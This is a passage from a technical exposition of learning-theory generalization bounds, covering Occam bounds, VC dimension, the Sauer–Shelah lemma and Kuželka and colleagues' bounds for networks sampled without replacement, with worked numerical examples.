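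Finding a short theory that fits can be much harder than proving a bound for it. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David apply the method to all C++ programs. The amount of data needed for programs of up to 1,000 bits is manageable, but an exhaustive search would have to check about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs.

### How the bound depends on the code

The length of a theory depends on the language the learner writes it in, an objection that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David raise themselves. If a short theory and a long one fit the data equally well, someone could invent a language in which the first takes 100,000 bits and the second takes three. The bounds would then give the second theory the better guarantee, although the theories and the data are the same.

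Either language is legitimate if the learner chooses it before seeing the data. Choosing a code is a weak form of committing to a theory in advance. A learner who suspects that friends of smokers smoke can reserve a one-bit string for that rule, which reduces the rule's bound from 0.20 to 0.066, almost as small as for a theory fixed beforehand. The codes for all other theories must then start with the other bit, which makes each only one bit longer, so the learner loses very little if the suspicion is wrong.

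A learner who gives the best-scoring theory a one-bit string after looking at the data would also calculate a bound of 0.066, but it would be worthless. This is the same mistake as choosing a theory by its score and applying the bound for a fixed theory. It may be harder to notice, because a language can look neutral even if someone has adjusted it to suit the result. This is most likely to happen with predicates. If the learner invents a predicate after seeing the data, a theory that took hundreds of symbols may take only four.

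The proof of the bound does not use simplicity, although the bound's name suggests that it supports Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, observe that key passages in the early papers could easily lead readers to think the results were meant to justify the principle. In his note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), Cosma Shalizi gives a deliberately absurd example in which the bound works for complicated rules. He numbers all possible classification rules and considers only those whose number has the form m to the power mᵐ, where m is a prime no larger than the sample size. Most of these rules are enormously long and complicated, but there are so few of them that if one fits all the data, the learner can be confident that it will do well on new cases.

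Short strings also work because there are few of them. I find no gap in Shalizi's argument, and it fits the formula, whose weights must add up to at most 1 but can otherwise favour any theories the learner likes.

### When constants can take any value

Unequal shares do not solve the problem for theories with real-valued constants. Since the weights add up to at most 1, fewer than ten theories can have a weight above 1/10, fewer than 100 can have a weight above 1/100, and so on. Going through these groups in turn produces a numbered list of all the theories with a positive weight. But no numbered list can contain all the real numbers, so whatever weights the learner chooses, almost all the age theories have a weight of zero and an infinite error bound. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by having the learner choose a probability distribution over theories instead of a single theory.

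The learner can decide in advance to use only constants with short descriptions. If t must be a whole number of years from 0 to 127, it takes seven bits, and the bound for the age theories is 0.092 instead of the 0.22 with 64 bits. This works well if whole years are precise enough.

It is less helpful when a program fits many constants to the data, because the fitted values are rarely round numbers. Kuželka and colleagues allow a theory to be a neural network that outputs true or false for each fragment. For a small network with 1,000 weights, each stored in 64 bits, ln|H| is about 44,400. With fragments of two people, the learner would need a sample of more than 44,000 people to bring the bound below 1, and about 4.4 million to bring it to 0.1.

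## How does VC dimension replace the count?

Theories such as "everyone is over 30" and "everyone is at least a day over 30" usually hold for exactly the same people in a sample. When they do, the sample gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Seldin therefore groups theories that agree on every sampled case. The learner can use the sample to choose a group but not to choose a theory within it, so luck in the sample cannot bias the choice within the group. Even if a class contains infinitely many theories, a finite sample divides them into finitely many groups.

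VC dimension is a number that limits how many groups there can be. The letters stand for the mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who proved the main result in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). Their proof assumes independent cases. To match it, suppose that each fragment is one person and that the learner draws people independently, so that m people make m independent cases. (Pairs of people from a single network overlap, which calls for a further argument.)

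### Patterns and the growth function

On any list of cases, a theory produces a pattern of true and false. For three people aged 20, 40 and 60, the age theories produce four patterns:

| Threshold t | Aged 20 | Aged 40 | Aged 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | true | true | true |
| From 20 to just under 40 | false | true | true |
| From 40 to just under 60 | false | false | true |
| 60 or more | false | false | false |

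Three cases have 2³ = 8 conceivable patterns, but no age theory is true of the person aged 20 and false of the person aged 40. The age theories produce r + 1 patterns on r people of different ages, and fewer if some people share an age. They therefore produce at most 1,001 patterns on 1,000 people, whether the computer stores t in 16 binary digits or 64.

The growth function of a class is the largest number of patterns that the class can produce on any set of r cases. Taking the largest number is cautious, but it lets the learner work out the growth function without knowing anything about the population. Vapnik and Chervonenkis give two extreme examples. For rays on a line, which are equivalent to age theories, the growth function is r + 1. For open sets on a segment, it is 2ʳ, because an open set can surround any chosen points with tiny intervals and leave out the others.

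### Shattering and VC dimension

A class shatters a set of cases if it produces every possible pattern on them. Its VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set it shatters, and d is infinite if there is no largest such set.

The age theories have d = 1. They shatter any single person, because t can lie below or above that person's age. They cannot shatter two people, because no age theory holds for the younger and fails for the older. If theories can also set an upper limit, as in "everyone is between 30 and 50", they shatter two people of different ages but never three, because any range that includes the youngest and the oldest also includes the one in between. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) extends this to theories that allow up to s separate ranges, for which d = 2s.

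They also discuss rules that restrict two measurements at once. Their example is "medium build", which they define for men as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5 feet 4 inches and 6 feet. If you plot weight against height, each such rule is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Benedikt and Mansutti (2026), in *How (and when) can you fit examples to logic-based hypothesis classes*, write the whole class as one first-order formula:

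y₁ < x₁ < y₂ ∧ y₃ < x₂ < y₄

Here x₁ and x₂ are a person's two measurements, and each choice of the four constants y₁ to y₄ gives one rectangle.

This class has d = 4. It shatters, for example, a set of four people whose heights and weights form a diamond. Two are 68 inches tall and weigh 150 and 190 pounds, and two weigh 170 pounds and are 64 and 72 inches tall. The smallest rectangle that contains any one or more of these people contains none of the others. For example, the smallest rectangle containing the lightest person and the tallest covers weights from 150 to 170 pounds and heights from 68 to 72 inches. This leaves out the person who weighs 190 pounds and the person who is 64 inches tall. A rectangle far from all four people selects nobody, so all 16 patterns are possible.

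With five people, one pattern is always missing. A group of at most four can include someone who is lightest, someone who is heaviest, someone who is shortest and someone who is tallest, so at least one person is left over. That person's weight lies between the lightest and the heaviest, and their height lies between the shortest and the tallest, so any rectangle that contains the group also contains the leftover person. Blumer and colleagues use the same argument for n measurements, where d is 2n.

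The rectangles do not shatter every set of four. If four people have the same height, a rectangle can only select a range of weights, so it cannot select the lightest and the heaviest without the two in between. Seldin points out that to prove a class has VC dimension d, you need to find only one set of d cases that it shatters, but you need to show that it shatters no set of d + 1.

### How many patterns a class can produce

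If a class has VC dimension d, it misses at least one pattern on every set of d + 1 cases. This may not sound like much of a restriction on 1,000 cases, which have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conceivable patterns. But every set of d + 1 cases among the 1,000 has a missing pattern, and together these gaps exclude almost everything. The Sauer–Shelah lemma gives the limit:

patterns on r cases ≤ C(r, 0) + C(r, 1) + … + C(r, d)

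where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of r. For d = 1 the sum is 1 + r, which the age theories reach exactly. For d = 4 and r = 1,000 it is about 4.2 × 10¹⁰. The rectangles can therefore produce at most 42 billion patterns on 1,000 people, whereas 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits.

The proof removes one case at a time. In the table above, if you leave out the person aged 60, the last two rows become identical and merge into "false, false". This one merger reduces the four patterns to three. In general, the number of patterns on r cases equals the number on the first r − 1 cases plus the number of mergers.

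The patterns on the first r − 1 cases still cannot shatter more than d of them. For the merged patterns the limit is stricter. Each of them occurs with both "true" and "false" on the last case, so if they shattered d of the earlier cases, the class would shatter those d cases and the last one as well, making d + 1. The merged patterns therefore shatter at most d − 1 cases. If B(r, d) is the largest possible number of patterns on r cases when the class shatters no more than d of them, then

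B(r, d) ≤ B(r − 1, d) + B(r − 1, d − 1)

This rule generates Pascal's triangle. When d is 0, only one pattern is possible, because any two patterns would differ on some case and so shatter it. Applying the rule repeatedly from there gives the sum in the lemma.

A simpler but looser limit is (er/d)ᵈ, where e ≈ 2.718 and r is at least d. For the rectangles and 1,000 people, it gives about 2.1 × 10¹¹, five times the exact sum. Both expressions grow only as a power of r. Doubling the number of people from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies the limit for the rectangles by about 16, but it squares the number of conceivable patterns. The growth function of any class either equals 2ʳ for every r or eventually falls below a fixed power of r.

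Vapnik and Chervonenkis first stated a version of the lemma in 1968, without a proof. *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) suggests that they omitted the proof because the paper was limited to three pages. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah each published the lemma in 1972. Sauer told Bottou that he had heard the question from Paul Erdős, who was visiting Calgary. He also recalled hearing that Shelah had asked Micha Perles to prove such a lemma, and that Perles did, but both then forgot about it until Shelah asked again. Shelah's paper was about model theory, the study of which structures make which sentences true. *Learnability and Definability in Trees and Similar Structures* (Grohe and Turán, 2004) counts it as one of three simultaneous sources for the idea of VC dimension, so the idea comes partly from logic.

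### Why the learner cannot just count patterns on the sample

We cannot replace |H| in the union bound with the number of patterns on the sample, as the village with twenty people and twenty different jobs shows. For the age theories and 1,000 independent cases, this invalid step would give a margin of 0.07.

The learner there samples one person, so only two patterns are possible, "true" and "false". Each theory, such as "everyone is a baker", has a gap of 0.95 with probability 1/20. The largest gap is 0.95 every time, although adding up over the two patterns would suggest that this happens with probability at most 1/10.

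The union bound adds up the chances of events that must be the same whichever sample the learner draws. "The theory that everyone is a baker has a gap of 0.95" meets this condition, but "the theory with the pattern 'true' has a gap of 0.95" does not, because a different theory may have that pattern when the learner meets a different person. Counting patterns on the sample therefore leaves out the effect of choosing a theory from the data, which the bound is supposed to allow for.

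A theory's pattern on the sample fixes its score but not its true probability, so it also leaves the gap between them undetermined. For example, the earlier theory that listed the combinations of properties of 20 sampled people holds for all 20, and so does any theory that is true of the whole population. Both score 1, but the list has a true probability of only 20 in a million.

### The proof with a second sample

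Vapnik and Chervonenkis solve both problems by imagining a second sample of m cases from the same population, which the learner never has to collect. They use it only to replace each theory's true probability, which depends on the whole population, with a score on finitely many cases.

Suppose that some theory has a gap of at least ε on the first sample. The second sample had no influence on which theory this is, so for the second sample the theory is as good as fixed in advance. If m is at least 2/ε², the theory's score on the second sample is within ε/2 of its true probability at least half the time. Whenever this happens, its two scores differ by at least ε/2. A large gap on the first sample therefore leads to a large difference between the samples at least half the time, which means that

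P(largest gap ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × P(some theory's two scores differ by at least ε/2)

The condition on m costs nothing, because for smaller samples the final bound is above 1 anyway.

Next, we can draw all 2m cases together and divide them at random into two samples of m, instead of drawing one sample and then the other. Every pair of samples has the same probability as before, because the cases are independent draws from the same population. We then hold the 2m cases fixed and consider only the random division, which amounts to swapping cases between the two samples.

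The union bound over patterns is now valid because the list of patterns the class produces on the 2m cases does not depend on how the cases are randomly divided. Two theories with the same pattern on all 2m cases have the same two scores in every division, so the bound can treat them as one. It therefore needs only one term for each pattern, even if the class contains infinitely many theories.

The last step is to find the chance that a single pattern divides unevenly. For example, suppose each sample has 100 people and a theory holds for exactly 100 of the 200. Its two scores can differ by 0.3 or more only if one half contains at least 65 of those 100 people, which happens in about one random division in 27,000. The age theories produce at most 201 patterns on 200 people, and none is more likely than this one to divide so unevenly. The chance that any of them does is therefore less than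 0.75%. The first step requires doubling this, so the largest gap over all age theories is 0.6 or more on fewer than 1.5% of samples of 100 people.

In general, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance for each pattern to 2 exp(−mε²/8). The exponent is weaker than in the bound for a fixed theory because the proof halves ε twice. It first replaces a gap of ε with a difference of ε/2 between the two samples. If the two samples differ by ε/2, each differs by ε/4 from the average of all 2m cases, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to this smaller distance.

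Multiplying the three factors together gives Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem:

P(largest gap ≥ ε) ≤ 4 × (growth function at 2m) × exp(−mε²/8)

The growth function is at 2m because the patterns are on both samples. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma it is at most (2em/d)ᵈ, so for m at least as large as d,

P(largest gap ≥ ε) ≤ 4(2em/d)ᵈ exp(−mε²/8)

In the village, the same method correctly gives no useful bound. Three patterns are possible for two different villagers, because a theory can match the first person's job, the second person's or neither. In each of the first two patterns, the theory scores 1 on one villager and 0 on the other however the learner divides the pair, so each pattern adds a probability of 1 to the sum.

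### What the bound gives

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( 8(d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ)) / m )

The formula no longer contains the number of theories, so it also works for infinite classes. For the rectangles with real-valued constants, at 95% confidence, the bound is 0.52 for 1,000 independent cases, 0.18 for 10,000 and 0.064 for 100,000.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis's limit on the growth function was slightly weaker than Sauer's, with an exponent of d + 1 rather than d. With their limit, the bound for 1,000 cases would be 0.58 instead of 0.52. Bottou reports that Sauer's limit is the best possible.

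The margins are wide partly because Hoeffding's inequality is crude here. In the example with 200 people, it bounds the chance of an uneven division at 2.2%, but the actual chance is 0.004%. The inequality does not account for the fact that two halves of a finite collection, divided at random, vary less than independent draws would.

An argument designed for one class can do much better than the general theorem. Blumer and colleagues consider a learner who sees people labelled as medium build or not and has to recover the unknown rectangle that determines the labels. The VC argument covers this task too, because checking every rule against the same labels produces as many patterns of correct and incorrect answers as there were patterns of classifications. Their general result guarantees, with 95% confidence, that a rule that makes no mistakes on 2,248 examples has an error rate of at most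 10%.

They also give a direct proof for rectangles. The learner chooses the smallest rectangle that contains everyone labelled "medium build". This lies inside the true rectangle, so it can be wrong only near the four sides. Along each side, they mark off a strip that contains at least 2.5% of the population. If the sample includes someone from each strip, the error rate is at most 10%. The chance that all m examples miss a particular strip is at most 0.975ᵐ. The union bound needs only four terms, one for each strip, and 176 examples are enough. The general theorem requires almost thirteen times as many, but it applies to any learner who finds a rectangle that fits, and to any class with d = 4.

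The proof also requires every event in it to have a well-defined probability. Blumer and colleagues give an example where the bound fails because this condition isn't met. If we assume the continuum hypothesis, a principle of set theory, we can reorder the numbers between 0 and 1 so that each has only countably many others before it. Consider theories of the form "everyone's number comes after c in this order", which have d = 1, like the age theories. After drawing any sample of numbers uniformly, the learner can let c be whichever sampled number comes last in the order. The resulting theory fails for everyone in the sample, so it scores 0. But it holds for all except countably many numbers, so its true probability is 1. The largest gap is therefore 1 on every sample. A finite population always meets the condition, and Blumer and colleagues expect virtually any class used in machine learning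 to meet it too.

### VC dimension, class size and the number of constants

To shatter d cases, a class has to produce 2ᵈ patterns, and each theory produces only one. A finite class must therefore contain at least 2ᵈ theories, which means that

d ≤ log₂|H|

The VC dimension d can be much smaller than log₂|H|. When t is stored in 64 bits, log₂|H| is 64 for the age theories, but d is 1.

Blumer and colleagues give an example in which the difference between log₂|H| and d grows with the number of properties. Suppose the data record n yes-or-no properties for each person. A rule gives each property a positive or negative weight, and holds for a person if the weights of the properties they have add up to at least some threshold. There are at least 2 to the power n(n − 1)/2 such rules, any two of which disagree on some possible person, but d is at most n + 1. For 30 properties, log₂|H| is at least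 435, while d is at most 31.

At the other extreme, d equals log₂|H| for the class that contains every way of assigning "even" or "odd" birthdays to 2n students. The class has 2²ⁿ members and shatters all 2n students. No two assignments agree on every student, so grouping them by pattern doesn't reduce the count.

d need not equal the number of constants in a theory, although the two match in the simple classes so far. The age theories have one constant and d = 1, ranges have two and d = 2, and rectangles have four and d = 4. Rewriting the age theories as "everyone is more than s + t years old" adds a second constant but leaves d at 1, because the new theories select the same groups of people.

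The difference can be much larger in the other direction. Suppose each person has some measured quantity x, and consider the theories "everyone's x satisfies sin(αx) > 0". They have only one constant, α, yet their VC dimension is infinite. To see why, take people whose values of x are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. For any pattern you want, let

α = π × (1 + the sum of 10ⁱ over every person i for whom the theory should be false)

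If the pattern for three people is "true, false, true", only person 2 is false, so α = π(1 + 100) = 101π. The values of αx are then 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π. The sine repeats every 2π, so sin(10.1π) = sin(0.1π), which is positive. The second value is just past π, where the sine is negative, and the third has a positive sine. These signs give the required pattern.

The same method works for any number of people and any pattern. Each person has a separate decimal digit in α/π, and changing that digit from 0 to 1 shifts the person's αx by π, which reverses the sign of the sine. The change leaves everyone else's sign alone, because it adds a multiple of 2π for people earlier in the list and too little to matter for people later in the list. A real number can have infinitely many digits, so a single constant can store a separate answer for every case.

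If the computer stores α in 64 binary digits, the class has at most 2⁶⁴ theories and d is at most 64. Limited precision makes little practical difference to the age theories, but here it makes the VC dimension finite.

### When VC dimension is infinite

For a class with infinite d, the growth function is 2ʳ for every r. The bound is then always above 1, because 2²ᵐ grows faster than exp(−mε²/8) shrinks. Seldin proves that no other bound can work for every population either, because for any sample size m there is a population in which the largest gap is at least 0.25 on average.

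His proof extends the example about students' birthdays. Because d is infinite, the class shatters some set of 2m cases. The proof takes these cases, all equally likely, as the population and labels each one by a coin toss. Some rule in the class then fits the labels of all m sampled cases but is wrong about at least a quarter of the population on average. Since this holds on average over the coin tosses, it must hold for at least one set of labels. Seldin deduces that the largest gap is at least 0.125 with probability at least 0.125, however large m is.

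The result is even worse for theories that hold or fail in each case, with no labels to predict. The class shatters the 2m cases, so it contains a theory that holds in the sampled cases and no others. This theory scores 1 on the sample, but its true probability is at most 1/2. If the population is instead a shattered set of 100m cases, the gap between the two is at least 0.99 on every sample.

A learner can therefore have a guarantee that covers all populations and reaches any desired accuracy as the sample grows exactly when the VC dimension is finite. Blumer and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for learning in Valiant's sense. Apart from trivial classes and the technical exception above, a class can be learned from a number of examples that does not depend on the population if and only if d is finite.

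But the bad population in Seldin's proof changes with the sample size, and a learner faces only one population. For a given population, Vapnik and Chervonenkis also averaged, over all possible samples of m cases, the base-2 logarithm of the number of patterns that the class produces on the sample. They showed that the largest gap shrinks to zero as m grows if and only if this average divided by m does.

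A class with infinite d can meet this condition. Suppose that x takes only 1,000 values in the population. The sine theories then produce at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns on any sample, however large. The logarithm of the number of patterns never exceeds 1,000, so its ratio to m approaches zero as m grows. However, the condition depends on the population, which the learner usually does not know.

Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, study the related question of how quickly a learner's error rate can approach that of the best rule in the class. In the worst case over all populations, the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√m if d is finite and does not shrink to zero if d is infinite. But for each fixed population, it can shrink almost exponentially fast, even for some classes with infinite d. These faster rates contain constants that depend on the population,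 so a learner who does not know the population cannot use them to calculate a margin for a particular sample.

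## Does the argument hold when the data are one network and not independent cases?

A sample of 1,000 people contains 499,500 pairs, and each person belongs to 999 of them. If Alice does not smoke, "everyone smokes" fails in all 999 of her pairs. The pairs are therefore not independent, and the classical VC proof, which requires independent cases, does not apply to them directly.

Ignoring the overlap between pairs makes the error bound far too small. In the earlier population where 90% smoke, "everyone smokes" has a true probability of 0.81 for pairs. If the 499,500 pairs were independent, the bound for a fixed theory would be 0.0019 at 95% confidence. But the score depends only on how many of the 1,000 people smoke, and it is within 0.0019 of 0.81 only if that number is 899, 900 or 901. This happens in about 13% of samples, so the bound fails about 87% of the time instead of at most 5%.

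### Why disjoint groups are not quite independent

Dividing the 1,000 people into 500 pairs with no members in common ensures that nobody affects more than one pair, but it does not make the pairs independent draws from the population. The learner draws people without replacement, so someone in the first pair cannot also be in the second, whereas pairs drawn independently can share a member or even be the same pair.

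Suppose the whole population is four people who form two married couples, and the theory is "someone is married to someone". It holds in two of the six possible pairs, so its true probability is 1/3. If the learner samples all four people and divides them at random into two pairs, either both pairs are couples or neither is:

| Pairs in which the theory holds | Two disjoint pairs | Two independent draws |
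|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| 1 | 0 | 4/9 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/9 |

The theory holds in both pairs three times as often when the pairs are disjoint as when they are drawn independently, so a bound proved for independent cases may not hold for disjoint groups. The difference shrinks in large populations but does not disappear. If you draw 500 pairs independently from a million people, someone will appear in more than one pair about 39% of the time.

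### Fragments that behave like independent draws

Kuželka and colleagues solve this problem by letting the groups overlap exactly as often as independent draws would. Their procedure produces a list of m groups of k people, all taken from the sample:

1. Write down the labels 1 to N, where N is the size of the population.
2. Draw m groups of k labels independently, so that different groups can share labels.
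3. Give each label that came up a different person from the sample, chosen at random.
4. Replace the labels in each group with the people who received them.

The sample always has enough people for this, because m groups of k contain at most mk different labels, and mk is at most n. In the example with two couples, the two groups of labels are identical with probability 1/6, share one label with probability 2/3 and share none with probability 1/6. The groups of people overlap with the same probabilities, which gives the right-hand column of the table.

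Their Lemma 1 states that, over the random choice of both the sample and the list, the m groups have the same distribution as m independent draws from the population. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023) proves a related result by running the procedure in the opposite order, which makes the reason easier to see. In that order, we first draw m independent groups from the population, which together contain at most n people, and then add randomly chosen people until there are exactly n. Nothing favours one person over another, so every set of n people is equally likely, just as in the learner's sample. For the same reason, once we know the n people, each of the original groups is equally likely to be any k of them.

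We can therefore think of any sample as built around m independent groups. The learner cannot tell which groups these were, but the proof doesn't require it to. We round n/k down to get m because, with one more group, the independent draws would sometimes contain more than n different people, too many to fit in the sample.

### From many lists to the score

A single list contains at most 500 of the sample's 499,500 pairs, but the score uses all of them, so the proof averages over many lists drawn from the same sample. Each group in a list is equally likely to be any group of k people in the sample, so the expected share of a list's fragments in which a theory holds equals the theory's score. With q lists, the chance that the average share differs from the score by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2qε²), by Hoeffding's inequality.

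This has to work for every theory in the class at once. Since the population is finite, only finitely many theories, say t, differ on it, and by the union bound the chance of failure for at least one of them is at most 2t exp(−2qε²). The number t may be very large, but the lists exist only in the proof, so we can make q as large as we like. As q grows, the bound goes to zero for any t, so t does not appear in the final result.

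Each list, taken by itself, is equivalent to m independent draws from the population, so the classical VC inequality applies to it. To get from single lists to their average, we use the fact that the largest gap between any theory's score and its true probability is, for the average, at most the average of the lists' largest gaps. This holds because different lists can have different worst theories, and errors in opposite directions cancel when we average. It is a case of Jensen's inequality, which says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values.

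All the lists have the same distribution, so their largest gaps all have the same expected value. This gives Theorem 1:

expected largest gap ≤ 2√( 2d ln(2em/d) / m )

The expected value averages over all samples of n people that the learner might have drawn. The VC dimension d measures how rich the class is, and the cases to shatter are now structures with k individuals. The effective sample size m measures the amount of data. The formula does not contain the number of theories or the size of the population, and it does not depend on how the relations are arranged. As Kuželka and colleagues point out, it is essentially the classical bound for independent cases with m in place of the number of cases.

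Removing the logarithm from this bound makes the constants so large that the result is worse except for very large samples. The bound also gets worse as fragments get larger, as it does for a fixed theory. In *Relational Marginal Problems*, which contains the first version of Lemma 1, Kuželka and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why learning with long formulas is difficult, since they have more variables and so need larger fragments.

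### A bound on the chance of a large gap

Theorem 1 limits the average gap over samples, but a learner with one sample needs to know how likely a large gap is. The proof can't simply replace expected values with probabilities, because a large average over several lists can be much more likely than a large gap on any one of them. Suppose there are ten lists, each with a largest gap of 1 with probability 1/20 and 0 otherwise, and no two ever have a gap of 1 on the same sample. Any one list has a gap of 0.1 or more with probability 1/20, but the average of the ten largest gaps is 0.1 with probability 1/2.

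Kuželka and colleagues avoid this problem by working with exponentials. Let T be the average of the lists' largest gaps, and let λ be a positive number. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the expected value of exp(λT) is at most the expected value of exp(λ × largest gap) for a single list. The classical VC inequality limits the latter, because it says that large gaps on a single list are rare. Markov's inequality then turns the result back into a probability:

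P(T ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λε) × expected value of exp(λT)

Setting λ to εm/4 gives Theorem 2, which holds for any ε above 0 and up to 1:

P(largest gap ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−mε²/4) + ε√(8πm) (2em/d)ᵈ exp(−mε²/8)

In the second term, (2em/d)ᵈ limits the number of patterns, and exp(−mε²/8) shrinks as the sample grows. Both also appear in the classical bound for independent cases, but that bound has a factor of 4 where this one has ε√(8πm). The factor ε√(8πm) comes from going from single lists to the full score. It grows only in proportion to √m, so the exponential soon outweighs it. The first term is the square of that exponential and makes little difference when the bound is small.

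### What using all the pairs gains

If one list is equivalent to m independent draws, the learner could choose a theory using a single list and apply the classical bound. Kuželka and colleagues argue against this because the procedure for drawing a list uses the size of the population, which the learner may not know, and because a single list can waste most of the information in the sample.

They show how much this matters with two random directed graphs. In both, the theory is "there is an edge from someone to someone", and the fragments are pairs. In the first graph, each possible edge is present with probability p, independently of the others. Two pairs that share a node still depend on different edges, so all the pairs are independent. The theory's true probability is about 1 − (1 − p)², which is 0.5 when p is 0.293. With a sample of 1,000 nodes from a very large graph, the standard deviation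 of the estimate is 0.022 for a single list of 500 pairs and 0.0007 for the full score. The number of independent pairs in the sample is 999 times m.

In the second graph, each node is a hub with probability q. A hub has an edge to every other node, and non-hubs have no outgoing edges. The theory fails only in pairs without a hub, so its true probability is about 1 − (1 − q)², which is again 0.5 when q is 0.293. But now the score depends only on the number of hubs in the sample. Using all the pairs reduces the standard deviation only from 0.022 to 0.020, so the 499,500 pairs give about the same precision as 604 independent ones. With q = 0.1 the equivalent number is about 528, and it approaches m, which is 500, as hubs become rarer.

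A bound that has to hold for every network therefore cannot be much tighter than a bound for m independent pairs, but it may be much too loose for a particular network. The sample contains some evidence of whether the bound is too loose. In the first graph, the theory holds in about the same share of each node's pairs. In the second, the share is 1 for hubs and about 0.29 for other nodes. Theorems 1 and 2 do not use this difference.

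### When the individuals are independent

A theory's score is a U-statistic, which is an average over all groups of k individuals in a sample. Wassily Hoeffding introduced U-statistics in 1948 and proved exponential bounds for them in 1963, assuming that the individuals are independent draws. Disjoint groups are then independent, so the proof doesn't need random overlaps. It divides the sample into disjoint groups and averages over the ways of dividing it. For pairs, this is like a tournament in which each of 1,000 players meets every other player once, over 999 rounds of 500 simultaneous matches. The matches in each round are independent, and together the rounds contain every pair.

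*Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* (Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, 2008) uses this method to prove VC bounds. The learner chooses a rule that decides which of two items should rank higher, such as two documents found by a search, and tests it on every pair in a sample of n items. The paper notes that its basic bound would be the same if the learner tested the rules on only n/2 disjoint pairs, so the proof gains nothing from the other pairs. In Theorem 2, the bound for the full score is usually even slightly weaker than the classical bound for a single list.

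Kuželka and colleagues found little earlier work to build on for sampling without replacement. Nandi and Sen had calculated the variance of such estimates in 1963, and their result also implies an effective sample size of about n/k. But the variance alone gives only a weak limit on the chance of a large error. For a theory with a true probability of 0.5 and m = 500, it limits the chance of an error of 0.1 or more to 5%, while the exponential bound for a fixed theory limits it to 0.009%. A VC proof adds up such chances over possibly billions of patterns, so they must shrink exponentially.

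### What the sampling assumption allows and excludes

The two theorems need no assumption about how people influence one another. Friends may copy each other's habits to any extent, because the network is fixed and only the choice of sample is random. The theorems do require every group of n people to be equally likely to be the sample.

A snowball sample, which starts with one person and follows links to others, violates this requirement. Suppose a million people are divided into circles of 1,000, and each person is friends with everyone else in their circle and nobody outside it. Everyone smokes in half the circles, and nobody smokes in the rest. A program that starts from a random person and follows friendships until it has 1,000 people will collect exactly one circle. "Everyone smokes" then scores either 0 or 1, although it holds for a random pair from the population with probability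 0.25. "Someone is a friend of someone" scores 1, although it holds for only one pair in a thousand. If the 1,000 people were instead sampled uniformly, the fixed-theory bound of 0.061 would hold for each of these theories.

Snowball samples are still useful in practice because they capture many more friendships than uniform samples do, although Theorems 1 and 2 do not apply to them. In the earlier network of a million people with a hundred friends each, a uniform sample of 1,000 people contains only about 50 friendships. The learner does not see the nearly 100,000 friendships between these people and people outside the sample.

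Missing relations cause a different kind of error. Suppose half of all pairs in a population are friends, but the data omit each friendship with probability 1/5. The score of "someone is a friend of someone" will then approach 0.4 instead of 0.5, and more data of this kind will not correct it. For the rule "anyone with a smoker for a friend smokes", the score can be too high, because missing friendships can only hide exceptions. The theorems still hold for the recorded network, so the learner gets a valid margin for how often a theory holds in the records.

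### Later results for a single theory

Much of the later work on sampling without replacement improves the bound for a theory fixed in advance. For example, *Removing the floor from Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities for finite-population U-statistics* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, including Kuželka and Wang, 2026) proves that the effective sample size can be n/k itself, without rounding down. With alice, bob and eve, only one pair fits into the sample without overlap, so m is 1. If each of the three pairs instead gets a weight of 1/2, the weights of each person's pairs add up to 1, and all three weights add up to 1.5, which is n/k. The bound for a fixed theory falls from 1.36 to 1.11, which is still vacuous. For 1,000 people and fragments of two, the bound stays the same, because 1,000 is even.

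Their paper also contains a bound that is much smaller for theories that almost always hold:

ε = √( 2σ² ln(2/δ) × k/n ) + (c/3) ln(2/δ) × k/n

Here σ² is p(1 − p) for a theory with true probability p, and c is the larger of p and 1 − p. In the sparse network, the rule about friends of smokers has a true probability of at least 0.9999. For 1,000 people and 95% confidence, this formula gives an error bound of at most 0.0037, compared with 0.061 from the earlier formula. This is still too large to show whether the rule works among friends. The learner also has to know σ², which depends on the unknown true probability. Ai and colleagues suggest that a version that estimates σ² from the data would be more practical.

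None of these bounds accounts for the size of the population, so they stay positive even when the learner samples everyone and every gap is zero. When each fragment is a single person, Robert Serfling's correction replaces the sample size n with n/(1 − (n − 1)/N), where N is the population size. This roughly doubles the effective sample size if the learner samples half the population. *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2013) describes and refines the correction. Ai and colleagues cite a 2023 paper that extends this kind of correction to larger groups, again for a single theory.

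### Other kinds of dependent data

In other work on networks, the data are random even before anyone takes a sample. One approach uses a dependency graph, which connects any two cases that may depend on each other. The survey *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (2022) describes how to prove bounds by dividing the cases into sets with no connections inside them, like the rounds of the tournament. For the pairs among 1,000 independent people, this gives 999 sets of 500, so the effective sample size is again 500. The method requires unconnected cases to be fully independent, but disjoint pairs are not fully independent when the learner samples without replacement.

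A dependency graph does not distinguish weak dependence from strong. Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies*, instead let dependence fade with distance in the graph, as it might for house prices in different neighbourhoods. The faster it fades, the tighter their bounds are. Using these bounds requires some knowledge of how strongly cases influence one another, whereas using those of Kuželka and colleagues requires knowing only how the sample was drawn.

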